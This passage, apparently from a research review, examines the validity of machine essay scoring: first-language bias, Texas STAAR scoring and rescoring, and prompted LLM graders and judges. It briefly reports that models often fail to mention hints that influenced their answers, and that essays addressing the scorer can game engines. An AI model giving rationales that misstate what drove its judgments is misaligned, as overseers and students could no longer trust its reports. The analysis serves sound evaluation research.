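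A language model might also recognise a writer's background and score the essay differently because of it. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested this by asking GPT-4o to guess students' gender and first-language background from their essays. When it did guess language background, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. In some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. The recognition may have caused these larger errors, but essays that are easy to identify probably also contain more unusual phrasing, which could affect the score directly. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model the same essay with different stated backgrounds.

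*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons by first language. Gayed trained a version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 on 480 scored TOEFL essays and used it to score 12,100 others, 1,100 from each of 11 language groups. The public data show only whether human raters placed an essay in a low, medium or high band. The model's band matched the human band for 78% of the essays, with a QWK of 0.70.

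Within each band, however, it gave speakers of European languages higher scores than speakers of East Asian languages. The gap was 0.21 points on low-band essays, 0.33 on medium-band essays and 0.30 on high-band essays, on a scale that runs to 5. For each group, the next table shows the average difference in score from other essays in the same band, in standard deviations, and the share of the group's essays that human raters placed in the high band.

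| First language | Rated high by people | Machine score compared with others in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

Gayed found no sign that the number of training essays from each group caused the differences. Korean and Spanish speakers, for example, had written 56 and 52 of them, but their results went in opposite directions. He leaves two explanations open. The model may respond to habits linked to a writer's first language, or European writers may really write better than East Asian writers within the same broad band.

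The table gives the second explanation considerable support. The two columns rank the languages in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.96), and Hindi speakers, who are neither European nor East Asian, also fit the pattern. An unbiased machine would produce a similar order, because a group with a higher average tends to have higher true scores within any band, as in the example with essays rated 3.5. Bias is still possible, but differences within bands cannot establish it without the original ratings or a second set.

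There is somewhat better evidence that language models overrate German speakers. Gayed reports that Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) tested a trained version of GPT-3.5 on 880 essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. It gave all four groups higher scores than human raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers (SMD 0.29). Squeezing scores towards the middle would normally lower a strong group's average, so it is unlikely to have caused this result. But the model was trained on essays by the same four groups on the same prompts, so results might differ for other groups or new topics.

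## What happens when machine scores are put to use?

A biased score causes harm when someone acts on it, for example by holding a student back. Accurate scores also have effects, some of them unintended. Testing specialists generally agree that someone should study these effects, but they disagree about whether bad effects can make a score less valid.

### Do consequences belong to validity?

Samuel Messick's best argument for including consequences in validity was that they can reveal what a score means. If schools respond to a new scoring engine by drilling students in long introductions, and scores go up, the engine probably rewards something other than good writing. Messick counted a bad effect against validity only if it came from a fault in the measurement, such as construct underrepresentation. If students fail a writing test because they write badly, their disappointment doesn't make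 the scores invalid.

Michael Kane treats the use of a score as a claim that needs its own support. A college that puts low scorers in a remedial course is claiming that the course will help them. If they end up worse off than similar students who skipped it, that use of the scores has failed, however accurately the test measured their writing.

James Popham, an American testing specialist, argued in 1997 that consequences matter but do not belong in the definition of validity. An accurate score is still accurate after a school misuses it. Calling it invalid confuses the quality of the measurement with the quality of the decision, and blames test developers for choices they may not control. Cizek uses similar reasoning to separate what a score means from how it is used.

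The dispute affects when a testing program can say it has finished validating its scores. Under Popham's definition, the program can stop once it has good evidence of what the scores mean, leaving the effects to a separate study that may never happen, while under Kane's it can't call a use valid until someone has looked at the effects. Popham's distinction helps a program tell scoring problems from policy problems, which matters because a better engine will not fix a bad policy. But the meaning of scores and the effects of using them are hard to separate for a scoring engine, since people may write differently for a machine and so change what the scores mean.

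### How the machine's role changes the risk

A testing program can use machine scores alone, average them with human ratings, or use them only to decide which human ratings to review. Suppose two essays both deserve a 3, but the engine gives one a 4 because it contains long words and gives the plainer one a 2. Human raters give each essay a 3 in 80% of cases, a 2 in 10% and a 4 in 10%. When machine scores are used only for review, an expert rescores an essay if its machine score and human rating differ by more than one point. Assume the expert's score is always correct.

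| Role of the engine | Average score, long words | Average score, plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Averaged with one human rating | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Checks the human rating | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Checking human scores is by far the engine's safest role, but some of its bias remains even though its own score never counts. If a rater gives the long-worded essay a 2, the engine's 4 triggers a review that restores the missing point, but if a rater gives the plain essay a 2, the engine gives it the same score and the error isn't caught. The check halves the number of wrong scores, but the remaining errors all favour the writer of the long-worded essay.

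### What good agreement can hide

Replacing human raters can also change results for a whole population. Suppose an engine's essay scores average half a point below human scores. If essay scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0.14 in size, within the usual limit of 0.15. Now suppose total test scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the pass mark is the average. Lowering every total by half a point would cause about 2% of all students to fail instead of pass. In a school grade of 400,000 students, that is about 8,000 people.

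Whether a harsh scoring engine causes more students to fail depends on *equating*, the adjustment that makes scores from different versions of a test comparable. In Texas, the number of points a student needs for each performance level varies with the difficulty of the questions, as the Texas Education Agency's *Performance and Proficiency Levels* explains. If a testing program estimates difficulty from this year's machine scores, a harsh engine makes the essay question look harder, and the pass mark falls to compensate. If the program set the pass mark earlier from human ratings, more students fail. Even a correct adjustment only protects the average student, so those whose writing the engine undervalues more than most still lose points.

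The essay's influence on the total can change too. Suppose a reading section has a standard deviation of 10 points and an essay has one of 5, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The essay's share of the variance in total scores is its own variance plus its covariance with the reading section, divided by the total variance:

$$\frac{25 + 25}{100 + 25 + 2 \times 25} = 29\%$$

If the engine's scores have a standard deviation of only 4 points and the correlation stays the same, the essay's share falls to 23%. Writing would still be worth the same number of points on the test, but it would matter less to how students rank.

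### Why Texas turned to machine scoring

Texas uses results from the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) to grade every school and district from A to F. According to The Texas Tribune, five consecutive failing grades at one school can lead to sanctions against its district, including a state takeover.

Starting in 2023, a new law required at least a quarter of the points on each test to come from questions that are not multiple choice. *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025) reports that the 2024 tests produced about 15.8 million written answers, which the state had to grade and report within 21 days. The state estimated that grading them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million. It began using a scoring engine in December 2023. The Austin Chronicle reports that the state hired about 15,000 human scorers in 2023 and almost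 10,000 fewer in 2024, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. Any account of the consequences should include this saving. Sarah Walker, an English teacher who regrets the use of machine scoring, told the newspaper that she would probably still rather see the money go to classrooms than to human scorers.

The engine scores every answer, and the state then sends about a quarter of them to human raters. Around 10% are chosen at random to check the engine. Others are sent because they contain many unfamiliar words, received an odd score, or got a low confidence rating from the engine. When a person scores an answer, that score is used instead of the engine's.

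"Confidence" here is a statistical prediction of whether the engine's score will match the final human score. Each version of the engine flags the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence, however easy or hard the question is. An essay that fools the engine by imitating good writing might not be flagged, so this check can't replace tests with deceptive essays.

### What the state's evaluation measured

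The Texas Education Agency evaluated the engine's scores on the spring 2024 reading and language arts tests, mainly by comparing them with human scores on the random sample. For the eight essays, QWK was between 0.86 and 0.92 for ideas and between 0.81 and 0.88 for conventions. Every question met the agency's criteria.

The flagged answers were harder to score. Among low-confidence essays, QWK between engine and people fell to between 0.51 and 0.76 for ideas and to as low as 0.38 for conventions. People also had trouble with these essays, and on one essay the QWK between two raters' scores for conventions was only 0.32. Sending a doubtful essay to people removes the engine's error, but their score may not be very reliable either.

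The agency took its main thresholds from Williamson and colleagues' 2012 framework, although the Texas engine usually scores alone rather than alongside a human rater. It also applied the general limit of 0.15 on the standardized mean difference (SMD) to each student group, instead of the framework's stricter group limit of 0.10. The engine would have exceeded the stricter limit in a few cases. For example, it scored white third graders 0.15 standard deviations lower on conventions than human raters did.

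School districts were more worried about zeros. Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students were getting a zero, depending on the grade. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, pointed out that about eight in ten written answers on one English test got a zero in December 2023, the first machine-scored round, compared with roughly a quarter when people scored the spring test. The agency replied that many students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score.

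The evaluation partly answers this complaint. On the random sample, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did on each of the eight essay tasks. In fifth grade, people gave a zero to 47% of essays and the engine to 38%. Going back to human scoring would have produced more zeros for essays like these.

But the random comparison leaves out about 10% of essays, which got an automatic zero without any human reading. Among third graders, the share was almost 16%. Most of these essays had fewer than nine words or consisted largely of text copied from the test. A person would probably have given most of them a zero too, but the evaluation did not test this. The copying rule applies when 80% of a response matches the test materials, so a student who quoted a lot and then added a few good sentences could have lost every point.

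The critics also wanted to know whether the new scoring had lowered results for students and schools, and whether the engine could recognize merit in unusual writing. The evaluation reports no pass rates, school ratings or comparisons with outside measures of writing. It found that the average scores were close, so the engine's ratings are unlikely to have had a large overall effect, but this doesn't show how they affected a particular school or a student near a cutoff.

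### The lawsuit and the rescoring requests

In August 2024, five districts sued to stop the state from publishing its school ratings, partly because they doubted the machine scores. Another 28 joined them, and a trial court blocked the ratings. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision in July 2025. The districts had presented administrators who found some results inexplicable, but no testing experts. The state's experts had defended the engine at length. State law required an independent body to find the tests valid and reliable, and a committee of experts had done so. The law did not say whether people or machines should grade the tests. The court stressed that it could judge whether the rating system was legal, not whether it was wise or fair, so its ruling is weak evidence about the quality of the scores.

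The districts also pointed to their success in having people rescore answers. The court replied that a different human score shows disagreement but does not show which score was right. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to the state's evaluation of the engine, which relied on agreement with human scores.

Rescoring requests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Texas Tribune figures in Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). More than 13,300 of the 2026 requests (about 21%) led to a higher score.

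That is less alarming than it sounds, because a review can't lower a score and ordinary disagreement between scorers can therefore only raise results. In the 2024 random sample, engine and human scores for ideas differed on 41% to 51% of essays, and their averages were close. If people had rescored those essays under the same rule, roughly 20% to 25% would have gained points on the ideas score alone. Districts also choose to review answers whose scores they expect to rise, which should push the rate higher.

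The engine had originally scored 58% of the answers whose scores improved in 2026, and people had scored the other 42%, although the engine scores about three quarters of all answers. To tell whether human scores were more likely to be wrong, we would need to know who had scored all the answers that districts sent in. People also get the answers that are hardest to score.

The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to dismiss. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal, 2025) reports that Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring and 85% received higher scores. In almost 40% of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted, compared with 28% for all grades. Scoring noise rarely produces gains that large. Districts may have selected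 tests that had received automatic zeros, which would explain some of the gains, but then the rules for automatic zeros need another look. *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, from the teachers' association ATPE, reports that no third grader in the state received full credit on the essay in 2026. In the 2024 sample, human raters had given 2% of third graders full marks for ideas.

Small score corrections can matter a great deal to individual students. At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. Rescoring in Arlington raised the scores of 38 schools, and some moved from an F to a D.

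But access to these corrections is uneven. A request costs $50 if the score doesn't improve. The Dallas school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the fee themselves. Students benefit only if their district is willing to pay for the requests.

### What Texas has changed

In September 2025, Texas's governor signed House Bill 8, which requires people to rescore some essays without waiting for a request, starting in the 2027–28 school year. Since December 2025, the state has already rescored the essay of any student whose total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

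This removes the fee where an error is most likely to matter. It also makes the correction one-sided, because a student who barely passed through a lucky score keeps that score. If reviews still can't lower scores, the policy will raise pass rates even if the engine and the students don't change. Texas may reasonably consider an undeserved fail worse than an undeserved pass, but it should allow for the new rule when it compares results with earlier years.

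Some score corrections involve answers that the engine did not score. In September 2026, for example, about 27,200 students gained credit after experts reviewed very short typed answers, such as a misspelled "first".

New tests will replace STAAR in 2027–28. The requirements include results within two business days, according to *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026) from ESC Region 4, one of the state's regional education centres. That leaves even less time for people to score essays.

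### Do students write for the machine?

The American National Council of Teachers of English publicly opposed machine scoring in 2013. It argued that computers can't judge qualities such as logic and that students can game them. It also warned that scoring engines built for specific prompts give teachers less reason to invent interesting writing tasks, and that writing loses its purpose when nobody reads it.

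Laura Aull makes a related argument in *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (2024). Using a scoring engine implies that what it measures is what matters in writing, and the engine can't take account of a text's audience and situation. But she sees a problem with human scoring too. Raters tend to undervalue essays in nonstandard English even when the answers are just as good, and a carefully designed engine might reduce that bias.

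These are reasons to expect machine scoring to change how people teach and write, but there is much less evidence that it does. Some of that evidence is one teacher's recollection. Walker, the Austin teacher, tells her students that a machine will score their state essays, and thinks she once had AI score a practice essay to show them the kind of evaluation they would get. The agency also says that its engine works differently from chatbots such as ChatGPT, so students who practise with a chatbot may be adapting to a different system from the one that will score them. The Maryland students' increasingly long drafts in Revision Assistant don't settle the question either.

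Students wrote formulaic five-paragraph essays to please human examiners long before scoring engines existed. To isolate the engine's effect, researchers could randomly assign students to be told that either a person or a program will score their essay, then have raters compare the essays without knowing which group wrote them. This would measure only students' immediate reaction, not the effect of years of teaching to the engine.

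Texas has one partial safeguard. It retrains the engine on newly scored essays during each test administration. If students start padding their essays and human raters don't reward it, retraining can reduce the weight the engine gives to length, but if the raters do reward padding, the engine will too.

### Legal duties

American federal law requires states to use their school tests only for purposes for which they are valid and reliable, in line with recognised professional standards. This requirement gives the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* some legal weight but sets no threshold for scoring engines. Texas law is similarly general. A 2025 Texas bill proposed allowing machine scoring only if developers trained the engine on a representative sample, including disadvantaged and bilingual students, and showed that its scores were valid and reliable. Another proposed letting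 parents request a free human rescore if their child failed a machine-scored test.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate learning outcomes or determine admission to education. Their providers must manage risks, document how the systems work, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, a change that needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

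The Act makes exceptions for some systems that only check work a person has already done, and gives the example of a program that flags grades that depart from a teacher's usual pattern. An engine that checks human ratings might therefore be exempt from duties that apply to one that scores alone. This lighter treatment broadly matches the lower risk, although a biased engine can still influence results by determining which human errors get corrected.

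## What more must be shown when a language model scores the essays?

A testing program can now score an essay by giving a large language model the question, the rubric and the essay and asking for a score. This method doesn't require handcrafted features or scored training essays, but without them the testing program loses much of the evidence that developers of older engines could use. In their 2025 paper on generative AI, Casabianca and colleagues discuss what should replace that evidence.

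### From trained raters to prompted models

Casabianca and colleagues put five ways of scoring in order of transparency, starting with the one whose scores are easiest to explain.

| Method | Where the score comes from | Does it learn from human ratings of such essays? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained rater | A person applies the rubric | Raters train on scored samples |
| Engine with construct features | A formula combines measures such as grammar and organization | Yes |
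| Engine with general language features | A model combines keywords or short sequences of words | Yes |
| Engine with embeddings | A model combines the numbers by which a language model represents the text | Yes |
| Prompted language model | The model generates a score in reply to instructions | Only if developers train it further |

If a testing program has shown that its raters follow the rubric, that evidence also partly supports the scores of an engine that predicts their ratings well, even if the engine's features are hard to interpret. A prompted model has no such link to the raters. Its instructions include the rubric, but nobody can see how it uses the rubric, and its standard for good writing comes from training text that the testing program did not choose.

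Developers can still compare the model's scores with human ratings afterwards. Casabianca and colleagues say developers must rely heavily on this comparison because they have no other direct way to trace a score back to the rubric.

Joanna Williamson (2026) points out in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, that a prompted model can't learn bias from a test's human marks, because it isn't trained on them. This is an advantage, but the model may have learned a similar bias from its training data, which the testing program usually can't inspect.

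### Choosing and instructing the model

Casabianca and colleagues want developers to justify their choice of model, preferably after trying several, and to keep a record of the prompts they tested. If developers *fine-tune* the model (train it further on scored essays), they should also show that those essays represent the people who take the test. A model fine-tuned only on essays by Spanish speakers might score other groups' essays inaccurately.

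Published studies often lack these records. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and planned to note how each one had used prompts and fine-tuning, but they dropped that plan because the information was so often unclear or missing.

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a language model's scoring error. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They first tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments. Across the prompts, Gemini's root mean squared error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks out of 100, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5.

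Adding the university's full rubric did not improve any model's accuracy and made Gemini less accurate. The most accurate prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric. This complicates a validity argument, because the rubric defines what the mark is supposed to mean. A developer who chooses a prompt only for its agreement with human raters may leave out the rubric.

Developers also need to test the engine on atypical responses, including essays with text that addresses the scorer instead of answering the question. Newer engines may be more vulnerable to older tricks. Williamson cites a comparison by Lottridge and colleagues in which engines based on the language model BERT were more likely than a classical engine to overrate shuffled words and off-topic essays.

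### The GPT-4 demonstration

Casabianca and colleagues tried their list on essays from three tests that already had human ratings and e-rater scores. They gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 the question and rubric but no scored examples. The table shows the quadratic weighted kappas (QWK).

| Test | Essays | GPT-4 and human | E-rater and human | GPT-4 and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
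| Praxis | 357 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| TOEFL | 246 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

E-rater agreed with human raters better than GPT-4 did on all three tests, as expected, since it was built to predict their ratings. On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4's scores also tended toward the middle of the scale. Its median score was one point above the human rating for essays rated 1, 2 or 3, and one point below it for those rated 6.

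GPT-4 could still be useful if it noticed something that e-rater missed. To find out, the researchers calculated *partial correlations*. With $H$ for the human rating, $G$ for GPT-4 and $E$ for e-rater, the formula is

$$r_{HG\cdot E} = \frac{r_{HG} - r_{HE}\,r_{GE}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HE}^2)(1-r_{GE}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings, which removes whatever e-rater's scores can predict in both, was 0.32 on the TOEFL, down from an ordinary correlation of 0.61. E-rater's correlation with the human ratings fell less, from 0.67 to 0.48, after the same adjustment for GPT-4's scores.

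E-rater alone accounts for 45% of the variance in TOEFL ratings, and adding GPT-4 raises this to about 51%. On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4 adds only 4 or 5 percentage points. GPT-4 seems to capture something that affects raters' scores and that e-rater misses. That could be the quality of the argument, but it could also be an irrelevant writing habit that raises scores from both GPT-4 and the raters.

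The researchers then averaged different scores and correlated the results with a second human rating, for the essays that had one.

| Score | GRE (275 essays) | Praxis (269) | TOEFL (123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human rating | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| E-rater | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| First human rating and e-rater | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| First human rating and GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
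| E-rater and GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

On the TOEFL, the two machines together agreed with the second rater much better than the first rater did. This comparison is a little unfair to people, because averaging cancels out some errors. If any two raters correlate at $r$, the average of two should correlate with a third at

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}$$

That gives 0.76 for the TOEFL, which the two machines still exceed, and 0.95 for Praxis, which is far above both machines.

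The TOEFL result may not replicate. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.79 with the second rating on these 123 essays but at only 0.61 with human ratings in a larger TOEFL sample. On Praxis, the correlation was lower in the smaller sample (0.53) than in the larger one (0.71).

Casabianca and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to report GPT-4's scores on these tests without e-rater or human ratings. They had not compared the scores with those from other sections of the tests, scored the essays again later, or checked for differences between groups. Their prompt also told GPT-4 to give a zero to any answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher. They did not test the effect of this instruction, which could easily conflict with the rubric because an honest but weak essay can be frustrating to read.

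### Can a model explain its own scores?

Unlike older engines, a language model can give reasons for a score in ordinary language. Casabianca and colleagues recommend that experts review these reasons and compare them with experts' notes on sample essays. In the demonstration, content experts judged GPT-4's reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed.

Even a perfect result would have limited value, because a reason can be true of the essay without having affected the score. Suppose a model gives an essay a 5 and praises its clear thesis. The thesis may be clear, but the model might have given a 3 to a shorter essay with the same thesis. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) compares models' reasons with those of human raters, but this can't rule out the problem either, because a model may have learned what raters usually write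 about good essays.

Language models do not always report what influenced their answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on language-model judges, summarises experiments in which hints clearly affected models' answers, but the models, including recent reasoning models, often did not mention the hints in their reasoning. On essay scoring, Williamson quotes a 2023 warning by Naismith and colleagues that GPT-4's reasons may be rationalizations for decisions "actually grounded in biasing features".

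Changing the text and seeing what happens to the score is more informative. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) does this with lesson transcripts that models rate for teaching quality. A model lists the sentences that mattered most, and the researchers delete them. If the score barely changes, those sentences probably weren't the reason for it. According to the paper, researchers had not systematically compared models' explanations in education with established methods for tracing a score to parts of the text.

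The same approach could address one of Williamson's worries, that a model might base its mark on only the first half of an answer. A developer could replace the second half with nonsense and score the answer again.

A model's stated reasons are more useful for finding mistakes than for confirming scores. If a model says that an essay has no conclusion and the essay plainly has one, a person should check the score, because a false reason is a good sign that something is wrong. A true reason is only weak evidence that the score is right.

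### Has agreement improved since GPT-4?

Li and colleagues reviewed studies up to August 2025, in which QWKs ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 and many fell below the usual minimum of 0.70. Agreement tended to be higher for newer models, prompts with detailed rubrics and sample essays, and well-known public essay sets. About half of the studies used GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about more recent models.

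Results were not obviously better in the 2026 study by Corsi and colleagues, where the best QWK from any model or combination was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. No single model was best at every university. These results aren't directly comparable with the GPT-4 demonstration, because university coursework is longer and more varied than a timed essay. Each assignment also had only one final human mark, so the researchers couldn't estimate how much of the disagreement came from the markers. In earlier British studies, correlations between university markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93.

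All three models marked weak assignments too high and strong ones too low. Random error in the human marks would produce some of this pattern even with a perfect model, but the machine marks were also bunched together. Spreading them out raised QWK but also increased the average error, the same conflict as between QWK and PRMSE.

Corsi and colleagues also tested whether three language models could correct each other's errors, and found that they mostly couldn't. All three were wrong in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent, and averaging their marks brought no reliable gain over the best model. Some of these shared errors may be the human marker's, since a harsh human mark makes every model's mark look too high. Still, agreement among three language models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent examiners.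 E-rater and GPT-4 are a more promising combination because they work quite differently.

The models' marks also tracked surface features of the writing more closely than human marks did. The researchers measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary, readability and length. Human marks correlated reliably with five of them, and the models' combined mark with 20. Part of this gap arises because the combined mark averages three models, which removes noise and so strengthens the correlations. The pattern was absent at Nottingham, where fewer than half of the features correlated more strongly with the machine marks than with the human ones.

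Models whose scores correlate about equally well with human scores can still differ widely in how harshly they grade. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but one model scored the essays 30 points higher than people did on average, and another scored them 189 points lower.

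A difference like that matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest models failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. Sunkavalli then corrected the model's average using 100 essays with human scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but 16% of the essays now passed when they should have failed, because the correction removed the model's overall harshness but not its errors on individual essays.

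Sunkavalli compared the models with a second trained rater on 1,400 English essays from the 2012 scoring competition. The best model had a smaller error than the second rater on one of four tasks and a larger error on the other three. Newer model versions weren't always better. On the Portuguese essays, QWK fell from 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.25 with Sonnet 4.6.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that fitted automated systems for a French language exam outperformed human raters on every measure of agreement. But on essays that the raters disagreed about, the systems still relied on linguistic features, while people seemed to use other information as well.

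### Does the same essay get the same score twice?

Unlike e-rater, a language model may give the same essay different scores on repeated runs. Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. Setting it to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always eliminate it. Casabianca and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores still varied at zero, though a fine-tuned Llama model's did not. They want developers to score the same responses repeatedly, decide in advance how much variation is acceptable, and check that it doesn't affect some groups more than others.

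Recent models do fairly well on this test. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times at a temperature of zero. The marks were almost identical, although the least stable model changed the degree class on about 13% of the assignments.

Consistency is easy to improve by averaging several runs. Sunkavalli measures it with

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{essay})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{essay}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{run})/k}$$

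where $\mathrm{Var}(\text{essay})$ is the variance between essays, $\mathrm{Var}(\text{run})$ is the variance between runs on the same essay, and $k$ is the number of runs. On the Portuguese essays, these variances were 13,716 and 1,877 across the twelve models, which gives 0.88 for a single run and 0.96 for the average of three.

The formula does not account for harshness. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that scored 189 points too low, reached at least 0.80 with a single run. Running it a hundred times would give a very precise estimate but would not correct the harshness.

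### When the model changes

Companies that sell access to language models replace them often. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that review scientific papers, reports that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. In the study, the share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points from an earlier to a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points for Gemini. Running the same version again changed at most five verdicts, so a test of consistency within one version would not have revealed the drop.

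Sunkavalli found smaller but still serious changes in essay scores.

| Old and new version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, scores would fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if both groups wrote equally well. The direction of such changes is also unpredictable, since the previous Sonnet update made scoring more lenient.

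Testing programs can catch such changes by having both versions score a fixed set of essays. In Sunkavalli's data, the difference between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on which versions were compared. With 20 essays and a standard deviation of 104, the standard error of the average change is 104/√20, or 23 points, so a drop of 133 would be easy to detect. A drop of 19 would be hard to detect even with a standard deviation of 47, because the standard error would still be 11. Sunkavalli estimates that detecting a drop that small takes about 100 essays. A set of ordinary essays could also miss a change that affects only unusual ones.

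Sometimes the old version of a model is no longer available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. A testing program that lost access to its model could not reproduce a score that a student was appealing.

Testing bodies have mostly general rules for this. Williamson notes that owners may change models "without warning or notice". Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker of regulated qualifications in England. Williamson also summarises international guidelines that ask testing programs to review automated marking during and after each exam series, and to have a plan for errors and disruptions. In her summary, the guidelines set no limit on how far scores may shift when a model changes.

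Casabianca and colleagues consider models available only through a provider's online service unsuitable for keeping scores consistent over the long term, because the provider decides when to retire them. A testing program that runs its own copy of a model has more control. In both cases, they advise scoring the same set of responses in every scoring period, much as ETS has raters rescore old essays to check whether the raters' standards have drifted.

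Some testing companies avoid part of the problem by fitting their models to human ratings, though the models then also reproduce any flaws in those ratings. Avant, which runs language proficiency tests, fine-tunes a language model on a large set of its raters' scores until the model can output only a proficiency level (Avant, 2026). ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) likewise describes building the TOEFL's scoring models from human-scored responses and then evaluating them continuously.

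Part of the appeal of prompted models was that one model could score any question without new human ratings, but a program still needs many of those ratings to validate the model. English exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out in advance, so they would have little evidence about how a model handles each new one. Casabianca and colleagues warn that after paying for the necessary studies, a program may save less money than it hoped by using an off-the-shelf model.

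## Are language-model judges shown to measure the right quality?

A language-model judge, like an essay-scoring engine, can agree well with human labels and still respond to the wrong thing. Agreement is nonetheless the usual evidence that a judge works, and some researchers call it validity. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judges, measures "judgment validity" by accuracy, kappa and rank correlation, which all compare the judge's verdicts with existing labels.

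### How researchers decide that a judge is good enough

The benchmark in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses language models for three judgements. They decide whether a proposed law meets scientific requirements, how much of a hidden equation it recovers, and whether a formula written from memory matches the published one. To validate the judges, five experts each labelled 135 items per task without seeing the judge's labels. These are the kappas, with quadratic weights for the hidden equation:

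| Task | Judge and majority of experts | Pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific requirements | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Hidden equation | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Formula from memory | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |

The researchers accepted the judges because each of the judges' kappas lay within the range for pairs of experts. But the two sets of kappas are not comparable. The judges had to match a combined label, which is easier than matching another individual, as each expert had to do. The machines had the same advantage in the 2012 comparison of essay engines.

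Suppose five experts answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 90% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and both answers are equally common. The kappa between any two of them would be 0.64. Their majority answer would be right 99% of the time, so a sixth such expert would have a kappa of 0.79 with it. A judge that was wrong on 17% of the items would have a kappa of 0.64 with the majority, and would look as good as the experts if that figure were compared with the kappa between two experts, who are each wrong on only 10%.

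The benchmark's judges are probably close to expert level, since their kappas with individual experts were between 0.66 and 0.88. But the rule is weak, because a judge with a kappa of 0.62 would have passed it on the third task.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, set a more formal standard. They had 54 models compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and give each a 0, 0.5 or 1. Three people scored the same answers. To pass, a model's scores first had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the average human score. The second step used the model's average kappa with the three people:

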